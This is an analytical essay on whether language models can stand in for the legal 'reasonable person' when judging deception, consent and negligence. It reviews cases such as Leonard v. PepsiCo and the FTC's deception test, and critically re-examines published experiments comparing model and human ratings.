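# Language models as stand-ins for the reasonable person in judging deception and harm

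## What the law asks of a reasonable person, and how a model is made to answer

The reasonable person is an imaginary figure against whom courts measure what real people did, said or understood. A driver who hits a cyclist was negligent, meaning careless in the legal sense, if a reasonable person would have driven more carefully. An advertiser breaks US consumer law if a claim that matters to buyers would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. Judges, jurors and regulators mostly rely on their own sense of how ordinary people think. In recent years, researchers have also put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the answers with those of human respondents. In a related practice, AI developers use one model to grade another's outputs for deception or harm. Whether either practice makes sense depends on the legal question and on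 which features of human judgment the model reproduces.

Kimba Wood, a federal trial judge in New York, answered the question alone in *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999). *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024) reprints her whole opinion. PepsiCo had run a promotion that let customers collect points from drink packages and exchange them for merchandise, such as a T-shirt for 75 points or a leather jacket for 1,450. Its television commercial ended with a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet beside his school's bicycle rack, with a caption pricing the jet at 7,000,000 points. John Leonard noticed that customers could also buy points at ten cents each. He raised about $700,000, sent in a check with an order form for one jet, and sued when PepsiCo refused.

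Judge Wood dismissed the case without a trial because advertisements are not ordinarily offers, there was no signed writing, and no reasonable person would have taken the commercial for a real offer. To support the last point, she went through the commercial almost shot by shot. She noted that the boy flies without a helmet, that no school would give a student's jet somewhere to land, and that $700,000 for a $23 million aircraft is too good to be true. Leonard wanted a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation", arguing that a federal judge comes from a narrow slice of society, but she refused. She also refused to let him find out how other viewers had reacted, because even if others had believed the offer, that would not make the belief any more or less reasonable. The Second Circuit affirmed in *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (2000), substantially for her reasons.

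Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, treats this case as a prime example of what is wrong with current practice. He argues that Wood may have been more certain than her evidence justified, and that a judge in her position could now ask language models to play the teenagers the commercial targeted. The point about certainty seems fair, but Wood turned away evidence about actual viewers, and a judge who does that has little reason to admit simulated ones. Her opinion still leaves room for such evidence, because a judge may skip the jury in a contract case only where the words are so clear that reasonable people could not differ over their meaning, and that is at least partly a claim about how much people's readings vary.

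### One figure in several areas of law

In negligence law, the reasonable person sets a standard of conduct. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) traces this standard to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, though historians dispute the exact origin. Menlove built a haystack near his boundary and ignored warnings that it was a fire hazard. It caught fire and burned down his neighbor's cottages. He pleaded that he had done his best, but the court held him liable because his best fell short of the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Judges adjust the standard for some people, comparing a seven-year-old with a reasonable seven-year-old, a doctor with a reasonable doctor and a blind person with a reasonable blind person. They generally make no such allowance for cognitive disability.

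Contract law interprets a person's words as a reasonable listener would understand them. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes a 1907 case in which an employee told his company's president that he would quit unless his contract was renewed. The president told him to go ahead and not to worry. The president later denied that he had meant to promise anything, but the court held the company to a promise because a reasonable person would have heard one. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the seller of a farm insisted that he had been joking, but he lost because the buyer could reasonably have believed he was serious.

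Consent raises a related problem when a person agrees because of a lie, since they have agreed in one sense but not in another. Lawyers usually sort such cases by asking whether the lie was material. One influential definition comes from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of US case law that judges often follow. It uses the reasonable person to measure what matters to people, treating a fact as material if such a person would regard it as important in deciding how to act. A fact is also material if the speaker knows that this particular listener is likely to regard it as important.

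### Average, ideal or a mixture

Lawyers have never settled whether the reasonable person standard describes how people behave or prescribes how they should. In the simplest descriptive account, reasonable conduct is what most members of the community do. Jaeger connects this view with the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote of "a certain average of conduct", and with the "average man" of the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet. This account fits the language jurors hear, which often includes words like "ordinary". Its weakness is that whole communities can be careless. Rane gives the example of texting while driving, which the average person may occasionally do even though a reasonable person would not.

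One fix is to keep basing the standard on how people actually behave, but set it above the average. Jaeger calls this the aspirational reasonable person and places it at the ninetieth percentile of care, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a pedestrian slips on a banana peel that 25% of passers-by would have noticed. She was not negligent by the average standard, since most people would have slipped too, but she was by the aspirational standard, since someone at the ninetieth percentile of attentiveness would have seen the peel. Because the aspirational standard is still based on actual behavior, it cannot require what nobody in the community would do.

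Normative accounts can. The best known is the formula of Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. Take a warehouse owner who could prevent a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury with a $500 railing. The expected loss is $1,000, so leaving out the railing is negligent, even if no other warehouse in the country has one. Hand made the same point without the algebra in a 1932 case about a tugboat, *The T.J. Hooper*, where he held that some precautions are so imperative that universal neglect of them is no excuse.

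Other scholars combine the two views. Kevin Tobia calls reasonableness partly statistical and partly prescriptive. His experiments linked people's idea of a reasonable amount to both the average and the ideal amount. Jaeger suggests treating reasonableness as a function with several inputs, which would make the dispute about how much weight to give each input.

A simulation of ordinary people can at best estimate what ordinary people do, think or understand. If the legal standard is the average, that estimate gives a court most of what it needs. If the standard is aspirational, the court needs the whole distribution of conduct and then has to choose a cutoff. If the standard is Hand's formula, the court needs costs and probabilities, and a count of opinions can't replace them. No poll, human or simulated, can settle which of these standards a court should apply. Lord Reed, president of the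 UK Supreme Court, goes further. English lawyers traditionally picture the reasonable man as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, an ordinary London bus, and in a passage that Jaeger quotes, Reed calls evidence from real passengers "beside the point". Arbel claims less than some of his examples suggest. He thinks that what ordinary people do or believe need not determine what the law should require but can inform it, and that a judge who departs from lay opinion should at least know that she is doing so.

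The average and aspirational standards both concern conduct, such as how many pedestrians would have seen the peel. But researchers who question people or models about a case usually ask for a verdict, such as how negligent the pedestrian was. People's verdicts can differ from their conduct, because they often condemn in others what they do themselves.

### The federal test for deceptive advertising

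Consumer protection is better suited to simulation, because the regulator already accepts evidence about how people read things. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, set out its approach in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), with two commissioners dissenting. A federal appeals court cited the statement with approval in 1992 (Fair, 2019), and the agency restated its three-part test in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*.

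There must first be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, though the Commission need not find that anyone was actually deceived. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the Commission considers the whole advertisement, including how its parts relate to each other. The label on Listerine mouthwash claimed that it killed germs by the million, directly above a line about colds and sore throats, and the Commission held that the label implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds. An omission can mislead too, as when a dealer sells a nearly new car at close to list price without disclosing that its earlier use may have reduced its value, which lets buyers assume it had no such use.

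The second element is the reasonable consumer. The agency asks how consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would take the claim, and it does not hold sellers responsible for every outlandish misreading. Its stock example is the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the agency considers a reasonable member of that group. Terminally ill people, for example, may be especially open to exaggerated promises of a cure. A group may also know more than the general public, so the agency judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

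If the FTC had reviewed the Pepsi commercial, it would probably have asked how a reasonable teenager would understand it, which is close to what Leonard wanted from his jury. He might well have lost there too, because the agency generally does not act against obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

The third element is materiality, which means that the claim or omission is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, for implied claims that the seller meant to make, and for claims or omissions about matters such as health, safety and cost. In other cases it may require evidence, such as a reliable survey or the fact that the product costs more than an equivalent without the advertised feature.

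The commissioners often decide from the advertisement alone. When its meaning is unclear, they require outside evidence, and a case can fail without it. They once dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because their staff had not shown that buyers thought Alaska natives had made them. Acceptable evidence includes expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys and "any other reliable evidence of consumer interpretation". Simulated consumers could in principle qualify under that last phrase, but it would be hard to show that they are reliable.

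Debt collection law uses a different standard. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors to use false or misleading statements, and many federal courts applying it read a collector's letter as the "least sophisticated consumer" would. In *Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay, PC*, a federal appeals court explained that this protects "the gullible as well as the shrewd". The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, assumes a debtor who is neither shrewd nor experienced with creditors, though not the least sophisticated debtor possible. It has also held that the standard is objective, so the court considers how a type of reader would understand the letter, not how the particular debtor who sued understood it. The same sentence could therefore be lawful in an advertisement and unlawful in a collection letter. Asking a model whether "people"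 would find a text misleading leaves out which people, and the answer may depend on that.

### Effect, falsehood and intent

In everyday speech, "deceptive" can mean that a statement is false, that it misleads listeners into believing something false, or that the speaker intends them to believe something false. Each can occur without the others. The car dealer may say only true things and still mislead. "Danish pastry" is false if taken as a claim about origin, but it misleads almost nobody. A clerk who misreads a price tag to a customer says something false and misleading without intending to mislead.

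The FTC judges a claim by its effect, so it does not have to prove intent, and truthful words are no defense if the overall impression is wrong. Intent matters only when a seller meant to convey a certain reading, because the agency then presumes that reading is reasonable. Fraud is narrower. In the opinion that Mark reprints, Judge Wood lists its elements under New York law as a representation of a material existing fact, falsity, scienter (roughly, guilty knowledge), deception and injury. Leonard's fraud claim failed because he alleged only that PepsiCo never meant to hand over a jet, and under New York law an insincere promise is not by itself fraud.

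Rane thinks the emphasis on effect suits AI systems, whose intentions are hard even to define. She cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline to information its chatbot had made up. The deciding factor was how customers could reasonably understand the words. Anyone who uses a model to grade deception therefore has to specify what it should grade. A model told only to rate how deceptive a text is may mark down a harmless error because it is false and pass a misleading half-truth because it is accurate.

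### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. In training, the model predicts the next token across more text than any person could read, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. Developers then train it further, partly on people's preferences among possible answers. Arbel argues that both stages give models a "majoritarian bent", a pull toward common patterns. This helps when the question is what most people think, but it is a handicap when the question is how a small or unusual group reads something.

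Repeated runs differ because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model rating an advertisement from 1 to 7 gives the token "5" a probability of 50%, "6" a probability of 30% and "4" a probability of 20%. Over a hundred runs, its answers will appear in about those proportions. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favors the most likely token, and near zero almost every run will return 5. The variety in the answers therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, and may have nothing to do with how much people disagree.

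Each run of a model can serve as a *simulated respondent*, standing in for one person who answers a survey question. When researchers use a model through its programming interface, each session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones. Arbel uses this to copy a randomized experiment, assigning each session at random to one version of a scenario so that the other versions cannot influence its answer. This guards against a model's tendency to give the answer the questioner seems to want. A separate danger is that a model can recite results from its training text. Asking a model whether the Pepsi commercial was an offer is pointless, for example, because its training text almost certainly covers the case.

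A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as a particular person. In one, Arbel introduces Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who is married, owns her home, belongs to a mainline Protestant church and leans Democratic, and tells the model to answer from her perspective and not its own. Such prompts are meant both to add variety and to move the model away from its default voice of a well-read assistant, who may know the legal doctrine better than any consumer does.

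Running a model a thousand times differs from surveying a thousand people because every run shares any error in the model's tendencies. More runs only measure those tendencies more precisely. Arbel repeats his experiments on models from several developers, which helps to the extent that the models err in different directions.

A language model can also serve as a *model judge*. The researcher gives it a text, a scale, and a definition or scoring guide, and it returns a grade, such as 6 out of 7 for deceptiveness. Researchers usually treat this grade as the finding itself, often after a single run, whereas they treat a simulated respondent's answer as one opinion among many. Any bias in the judge's grade therefore goes directly into the result.

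### Agreement in direction, in level and in spread

Researchers can mean different things when they report that a model "agrees with people". In an example with invented numbers, five people and five runs of a model rate how misleading an advertisement is, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Another five people and five more runs rate the same advertisement with a clear disclosure added.

| | Without disclosure | Average | With disclosure | Average |
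|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Model | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

The model's ratings match people's in *direction*, because both fall when the disclosure appears. They differ in *level*, with the model's averages two points too high in one case and three in the other. They also differ in *spread*, because people's ratings range over five points of the scale while the model's do not vary between runs.

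Arbel mostly tests whether a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's when a fact in the scenario changes. If they do, he calls the model aligned with human judgment. This way he doesn't have to decide whether a 6 from a model means the same as a 6 from a person. The test is a sensible way to check whether a model responds to the facts that matter to people, and it is enough for some uses. For example, an advertiser choosing between the two versions above would get the right advice from the model.

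The model's ratings would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the disclosure had cured the problem. If the line between acceptable and misleading lies at 4, people on average put the corrected advertisement on the safe side, while the model puts it well over. The spread of ratings also matters whenever the legal question is about a minority. One of the five people still rates the corrected advertisement above 4, and the FTC might care about that person. Spread matters too for a judge who has to decide, as Wood did, whether reasonable people could differ. If a model gives the same answer every time, its answers will always suggest that reasonable people could not differ.

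## Judging lies: consent under deception and hidden fees

Arbel reran three published experiments with language models in place of people to see whether the models' answers would shift as people's had. One experiment was about negligence and two were about lies. Lies make a good test because ordinary people and legal theorists disagree about how a lie affects consent, so the results might show which group's views the models' answers resemble.

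### What people think a lie does to consent

Most philosophers, and many judges, hold that someone who agrees because of a deliberate lie has not really consented. Consent is supposed to let people decide for themselves, and nobody can do that while misinformed about the decision. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, tested whether the public agrees. She used more than two dozen scenarios about sex, surgery, police searches, medical research and contracts. In most of them, large majorities of her American respondents thought the deceived person had consented, even though they disapproved of the lying. They mostly thought that threats and extreme drunkenness did invalidate consent.

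This disagreement matters because courts often leave the meaning of consent to jurors. At Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault, the jury asked the judge for the legal definition of consent. He added nothing to the wording of the offense and told them that "the jury will decide what consent means to them". A lawyer preparing for such a trial would want to know how ordinary people are likely to understand consent, and Sommers's surveys suggest that legal training is a poor guide to that.

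Some lies did undo consent in her data. She asked 152 people about a woman who sleeps with a man because he has deceived her, and they rated the woman's consent on a scale from 0 to 100. When a married man told the woman he was single, the average was 79. When a man with HIV told her he had tested negative, it was 46. When a man climbed into her bed pretending to be his twin brother, whom she was dating, it was 26.

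There are two obvious explanations. People may care more about who is in their bed than about whether he is married, in which case the lies that most undermine consent are those that matter most to the victim. Or the partner's identity may be part of what the woman agreed to, while his marital status is a separate fact about him. Sommers calls a lie about what the thing is an *essential lie*. In her experiment, a *material lie* describes the thing truthfully but misstates a term the person cares about.

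In most real cases, a lie about what is being bought is also a lie about something that matters to the buyer, so Sommers wrote scenarios that separate the two. In one, Steve is close to earning a free trip to Europe through a store's loyalty program. To reach the spending target, he orders a $50 toy to give to a toy drive, so he has little reason to care what the toy is. In the essential-lie version, the salesperson says the toy is a bicycle, but a camera arrives. In the material-lie version, the salesperson says the purchase will count toward the trip, but weekend purchases don't count. Participants rated their agreement that "there was consent in this situation" from 1 to 7 and guessed how much the subject of the lie mattered to Steve.

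The other scenarios involved a tattoo and a man who volunteers for a medical demonstration. Sommers randomly assigned each of her 604 participants to one version of one scenario. They thought the material lies mattered more to the victim, yet they saw more consent after a material lie than after an essential one. Apparently, most people think a person can consent to a purchase even when a lie defeats its whole purpose. The gap in perceived consent between the two kinds of lie did not differ significantly across the three scenarios.

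### The shopper scenario on eight models

Arbel reran only the shopper scenario on eight models current in 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. He randomly assigned each of 202 personas to one of the two lies and kept that assignment across all eight models. Each session started with no memory of the others.

A session given only the text about the camera therefore could not adjust its answer to fit another session's answer about the points. Arbel then compared the two groups' averages, as a drug trial compares patients on the drug with patients on a placebo, and treated the raw scores as secondary.

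He also ran everything again without personas, leaving each model in its default role as a helpful assistant. That makes 202 × 8 × 2 = 3,232 judgments, each with a consent rating and an importance rating. The model averages below come from the runs with personas, and the human averages are Arbel's figures for Sommers's study.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Essential lie | Material lie | Difference |
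|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 | +1.04 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 | +0.35 |
| Importance to the shopper, people | 5.46 | 6.31 | +0.85 |
| Importance to the shopper, models | 5.00 | 6.41 | +1.40 |

(Two of the model differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

This is a success by Arbel's test, because both model differences have the same sign as the human ones and are statistically significant. The models reproduced Sommers's odd finding that the lie that matters more undermines consent less.

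The models' consent ratings themselves match people's much less well. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, people averaged 4.72 after the material lie, leaning toward saying that Steve consented. The models averaged 2.42, a fairly firm no. Switching from one lie to the other moved the human average across the midpoint, but the models' average was low for both lies and changed only slightly. If a defense lawyer used the models to predict whether jurors would accept that a customer in Steve's position had consented, their ratings would lead her to give up on the argument, even though the human average leans her way.

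A divided group can also average 4.72, so that average does not prove that most people thought Steve consented. Either way, 2.42 is a poor estimate of people's ratings. The models did much better on importance, where their averages were within half a point of people's for both lies.

Arbel reports the gap in consent ratings openly. He speculates that the models' ratings are low because developers train chatbots to hold firm ethical lines about consent. He acknowledges that his design can't test this idea and recommends that future work run the same scenario on a model before and after that stage of training. A few pages later, however, he lists "safety alignment" as the source of the compression in the ratings without repeating the caveat. He also writes in his discussion that the models compressed their consent ratings toward the middle of the scale, but the averages he reports are near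 the bottom.

### Which model matched best

Arbel's account of the best model is inconsistent too. He scores each model by its distance from the human result,

d = √[(Δc − 1.04)² + (Δi − 0.85)²],

where Δc is the model's shift in consent between the two lies and Δi is its shift in importance. A model whose shifts exactly equaled people's would score zero. With personas, Grok-4-Fast came closest at about 0.65, followed by Kimi K2 at 0.91 and Mistral Medium at 1.05, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last at 2.27. Without personas, GPT-5 Chat was closest at 0.89. Yet when Arbel summarizes his findings he names Kimi K2 as the best-calibrated model, and by his own distances it was the best in neither condition.

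The mistake is small, but a court or agency that relied on the summary to choose a model would choose the wrong one. The ranking also depends on the prompt and the subject, so even the right model might not remain the best choice if either changed. Mistral Medium, for example, came closest to people in the negligence experiment.

A more basic limitation is that the score uses only the shifts, so a model could get a perfect score of zero and still be two points too low on every consent question. The pooled averages in the table score about 0.9, which looks fairly good next to the individual models, but they put consent after the material lie 2.3 points below where people put it.

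With personas, seven of the eight models gave higher consent ratings after the material lie, and seven of eight gave higher importance ratings. Arbel reports p = 0.035 for each count, which is the chance of getting at least seven heads in eight fair coin flips. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, would double that to 0.07. The one-sided test is defensible because he predicted the direction, but the evidence is not overwhelming. He also writes in his discussion that seven of eight models reproduced both effects, which is true only if the same model was the exception both times. Otherwise, only six did.

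### Whether legal doctrine predicts the opposite

Arbel thinks this result shows that the models learned about consent from how ordinary people talk. Under legal doctrine, he says, the more a lie matters to the victim, the more it undermines consent. A model reciting doctrine would therefore have found less consent after the lie about the reward points, but nearly all the models found more.

I doubt the first step would survive a reading of Sommers. — 

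The common law has long distinguished *fraud in the factum*, a deception about the act itself, from *fraud in the inducement*, a deception about a side matter that persuades the person to go ahead. Under the traditional rule, only fraud in the factum cancels consent. Courts have used this rule to explain why impersonating a woman's husband to obtain sex is rape when other lies told to obtain sex are not. Sommers concludes that her respondents' intuitions roughly match this distinction.

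Scholars have criticized the distinction for decades, partly because whether a fact belongs to "the act itself" often depends on how one describes the act. As a result, legal writing is full of discussions of it. Arbel cites a section of the Restatement of Torts under which a misrepresentation about the essential character of the conduct makes consent ineffective. A model trained only on law books could therefore have produced the order he found, so we can't conclude from it that the models learned from ordinary talk.

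The level of the ratings is stronger evidence on this point, and it favors the other side. Sommers's central finding was that the public thinks consent usually survives deception, while the standard theory holds that it does not. The models gave low consent ratings after both lies, which puts them closer to the theorists on the question that most divides the two groups. Arbel may be right that this reflects later training rather than legal texts, but either explanation leaves the same problem for someone using the models to learn what ordinary people think.

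### A $2.99 fee in the fine print

The other experiment about lies allows a direct comparison with lawyers, because the original researchers surveyed both lawyers and laypeople. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, based their scenario on an FTC case against an auto loan company. A car buyer named William enrolls in a payment plan after a salesperson tells him he will pay no fees and shows him a flyer with the same claim. He signs the contract without reading it, and it includes a $2.99 fee on every payment. Over five years the fees total several hundred dollars, more than the plan saves him, and he would not have enrolled had he known about them.

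The lay participants were 57 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 57 legally trained participants were students (61%) and alumni of the Harvard and Yale law schools. Everyone rated three statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Lay average (share agreeing) | Legally trained average (share agreeing) |
|---|---|---|
| A court would require William to pay | 5.65 (84%) | 4.35 (51%) |
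| William consented to the fee | 4.77 (62%) | 3.51 (38%) |
| It is fair to make him pay | 3.26 (32%) | 2.79 (21%) |

The lay participants expected the law to be harsher than they thought fair. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers call them contract formalists, people who assume that every term in a signed contract is binding, even if the seller lied to get the signature. The legally trained participants were much less sure that a court would enforce the fee or that William had consented to it. The two groups did not differ significantly on fairness.

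Arbel gave the scenario to the same eight models, with and without personas, and asked the same three questions. This time he compared the levels of the answers, because a regulator who wants to know how the public reads a contract needs the public's actual answers. All eight models put enforceability highest, consent in the middle and fairness lowest, as lay people do. He presents this as one of his two main results and takes it to show that the models capture lay formalism.

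The table shows why matching the order of the three statements can't establish which group a model resembles. The legally trained participants put them in the same order as the lay participants, as Arbel notes when he describes the original study, so a model that judged contracts like a lawyer would also have passed.

Formalism is a claim about how the written term affects people's judgments, and the original researchers tested it by removing the term. In a follow-up with 100 lay participants and a similar car loan, the salesperson misled the buyer in both versions, but only one version of the contract mentioned the fee. Without the fine print, average agreement that the buyer had consented fell from 4.81 to 1.56, and belief that she was legally bound fell from 5.87 to 3.31. Arbel's method was built for this kind of comparison, but he ran only the version with the fine print.

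Running both versions would have tested formalism properly, but it still might not have distinguished lay people from lawyers. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also varied the fine print in the experiment with William. Both groups' ratings shifted in the same direction, with no significant difference in the size of the shift, though lay people gave higher ratings throughout.

### Nearer to consumers or to lawyers

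Arbel compares levels in two ways. In one, he counts how many of the 24 model averages (eight models, three questions) fall within one standard deviation of the lay average, and finds that 23 do. A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, and people's answers varied a great deal, so the acceptable ranges are wide. With the figures in the 2019 paper, they run from 3.90 to the top of the scale for enforceability, from 2.69 to 6.85 for consent and from 1.25 to 5.27 for fairness. All three legally trained averages fall inside them. Arbel calls the test coarse, but that understates its weakness, since a model that answered "4" to every question would also pass.

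His other comparison is more informative. He treats each group's three averages as a point in space and measures the straight-line distance from each model to the lay point and to the legally trained point. The two human points are about 1.9 apart. Five of the eight models were nearer to lay people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were nearer to the legally trained. Arbel reports that this result is not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Eight coin tosses would produce five or more heads 36% of the time. The result therefore doesn't support the claim in his discussion that the models "track ordinary consumers" and can serve as a check on what judges assume about the public.

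The results on the separate questions are more mixed and slightly more favorable to Arbel. On enforceability, the human groups were 1.3 points apart, and the models' pooled average did not differ significantly from the lay average. This is the experiment's best evidence that models reproduce something specific to lay people. On consent, the models were about midway between the two groups. On fairness, they rated the fee significantly less fair than lay people did, but the human groups hardly differed, so we can infer little from this about which group the models resemble.

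Personas moved the average model about 0.3 points closer to lay people on each question, and six of the eight models moved closer overall. The average reduction in distance was just significant (p = 0.049), but the count of six out of eight was not (p = 0.145). Distance from the legally trained group did not change significantly. Using personas would be reasonable on this evidence, but the gain is small and the benchmark is imprecise. With 57 people and answers this varied, each lay average has a margin of error of about half a point.

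The personas and the benchmark may also represent different populations. Arbel drew his personas to represent the whole country, with an average age of about 46. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers quote a description of Mechanical Turk workers as younger, wealthier, more educated and more Democratic than national samples. If a persona-prompted model answered exactly as the whole country would, Arbel's measure might count some of its accuracy as error.

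His description of the samples also needs correcting. He reports 127 simulated participants in the main text but 423, including 43 lawyers, in a footnote. He describes the legally trained humans as Harvard and Yale people in the text but as 92 clerks in California courts in the same footnote. The distances to "lawyers" depend on who the lawyers were, so a reader can't fully evaluate those distances until he corrects this.

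### Whether the models could have remembered the studies

Both original studies were public years before the developers trained these models. Sommers prints the two versions of the shopper scenario side by side in her appendix, with the questions underneath, and explains in plain words in the article which lie left more consent. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) report in their abstract that lay respondents, unlike legally trained ones, believe such agreements are consented to and enforceable. A model could have learned how people respond to these scenarios from papers that report the responses.

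The problem is one reason Arbel measures differences. He argues that a model may have learned from case law that a careful owner salts an icy sidewalk, but it can't anticipate the particular change an experimenter makes to a scenario or the score another session gave. This is a good argument for a new experiment but a weak one for a replication, because the model may have seen the published change in training. Separate sessions stop a model from comparing its answers, but they don't remove what it learned in training.

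He also points out that models can't memorize most of their training text. Meta's LLaMA-3, for example, has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 214 for each number, so it had to compress the text into general patterns. But a model may still retain the gist of a particular article, especially one that many other authors cite and summarize.

The results don't settle whether the models were recalling published studies. If the models had been reciting the studies in detail, their consent ratings in the shopper scenario should have been closer to people's. A vague memory that "people see more consent after a material lie" would explain why they got the direction right and the level wrong. A real grasp of lay intuitions combined with strict later training would also explain it. Arbel concedes that he can't completely rule out leakage from the studies, or the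 possibility that the models were responding to cues in the questions.

New scenarios would help much more than further analysis of the old ones. A researcher could invent new lies, survey people about them after the models' training had ended, and compare people's answers with the models' before publishing anything. It would be hard to decide in advance which lies are essential. In the shopper scenario, the toy seems obviously essential and the points incidental, but someone could equally say that Steve was buying points and got a toy with them. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) argues that researchers need a measure of essence that doesn't depend on judgments about consent. Otherwise "essential" may just mean "whatever people think undoes consent", and neither people nor models could ever fail the test.

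### Why 1,616 answers are not 1,616 people

Arbel pools all the models with personas and reports a consent shift of 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.50. The interval is narrow because it is based on 1,616 judgments, but these came from only eight models given the same 202 character descriptions, and all the runs of one model share its errors.

The sample is closer to eight when the question is whether language models in general reproduce the human pattern. Arbel does some of his analysis on that basis, counting models and also combining their results in a way that allows the effect to differ between models. The combined results give an average consent shift of about 0.4 points. These model-level figures deserve more weight than the pooled ones.

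Even eight may be too many. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) expect different companies' models to resemble each other because developers use similar designs, train the models to predict the next token on overlapping web text, and refine them in similar ways afterward. If seven models agree because they were trained on the same websites, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven strangers.

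Patel and colleagues asked 26 models, 20 times each, for reasonable amounts of 25 things, and compared the answers with those from a survey of 500 people. The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from the spread of people's answers on 20 of the 25 questions, mostly because the models' answers clustered tightly. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, for example, the models answered 24 almost every time. Patel and colleagues still found that models broadly tracked human judgments, and they cite Arbel's work as early evidence of this.

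They gave their models no personas, so Arbel's simulated respondents probably varied more, though not necessarily in the way real people do. He acknowledges in the negligence experiment that personas might only add random noise, which would make the answers look more human without making them more accurate. A researcher could check this using a pattern in Sommers's data. In the experiment that included the shopper, older participants saw more consent than younger ones, and participants with more education saw less. Sommers warns against reading much into this, because she tested so many combinations that some would look significant by chance. But if the pattern held up in a new survey, a 70-year-old persona should find more consent than a 25-year-old one with the same schooling, which would cost almost nothing to test.

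Arbel advises using simulated people to find out "what tends to matter", not to estimate how much it matters. He would let a judge consult them as a starting point, with the model, prompt and personas disclosed so that the parties could challenge them. This advice is sensible for a company deciding which of two misleading statements to fix first, but it understates the problem with consent. A juror in a case like Steve's has to decide whether the buyer agreed to the purchase at all, and on that question the models' ratings fell on the opposite side of the scale from people's.

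## Judging careless or excessive conduct: precautions and reasonable amounts

Arbel's remaining experiment is about carelessness, and the best-known legal theory of carelessness is economic. Under Judge Hand's formula, B < P × L, people must take a precaution when it costs less than the losses it would be expected to prevent. Jaeger based short hypothetical lawsuits on the formula and had mock jurors decide them. In one, Patrick Pendleton suffers burns in an accident that Dolman Transportation could have prevented by buying chemical trucks with reinforced sides. The reinforced trucks would have prevented a 5% chance of a $1 million accident, an expected saving of $50,000. Under the formula, Dolman was negligent if those trucks cost $25,000 more than ordinary ones, but not if they cost $75,000 more, however badly Pendleton was hurt.

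The formula is strict in two ways that matter for testing jurors. The result depends only on whether the precaution's cost is above or below the threshold, so the trucking company must take a $49,000 precaution but not a $51,000 one. Other trucking companies' practices also make no difference.

### What moved the mock jurors

Jaeger recruited 99 US residents on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them four lawsuits against companies, along with a standard Delaware jury instruction on negligence. In each case, either 10% or 90% of others in the company's position would have taken the precaution, and the precaution cost either 0.5 or 1.5 times the expected loss. Each participant saw all four combinations, one per lawsuit.

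The jurors gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two answers into one score on what he calls a 21-point scale. A juror who found no negligence scored 10 minus her confidence, and one who found negligence scored 11 plus her confidence. A fairly confident juror's score therefore changes a lot with her verdict. If her confidence is 7, she scores 3 for finding no negligence and 18 for finding the company negligent.

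Custom made a large difference. The average score was 10.27 when 10% of companies would have taken the precaution and 15.25 when 90% would have, and negligence verdicts rose from 49% to 77%. Cost made little difference. The average was 13.31 for the cheap precaution and 12.20 for the expensive one, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.134).

Most jurors did not simply follow custom, however. Only 19 of the 99 gave the verdict that custom supported in all four cases, and only 5 gave the verdict that cost supported in all four. When custom and cost both favored the company, 42% of jurors still found it negligent. Some of them may have thought that a company should pay for the injuries it causes whether or not it was careless, a possibility Jaeger raises.

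He also saw a flaw in his comparison. The two figures for custom differed by a factor of nine and the two for cost by a factor of three, so custom may have had more effect only because he had varied it more. He ran the experiment again with 111 new people and a much wider gap in cost. A $100,000 precaution would now prevent an expected loss of either $900,000 or $11,111. The jurors still ignored cost, giving an average score of 13.53 when the precaution cost far less than the expected loss and 13.70 when it cost far more.

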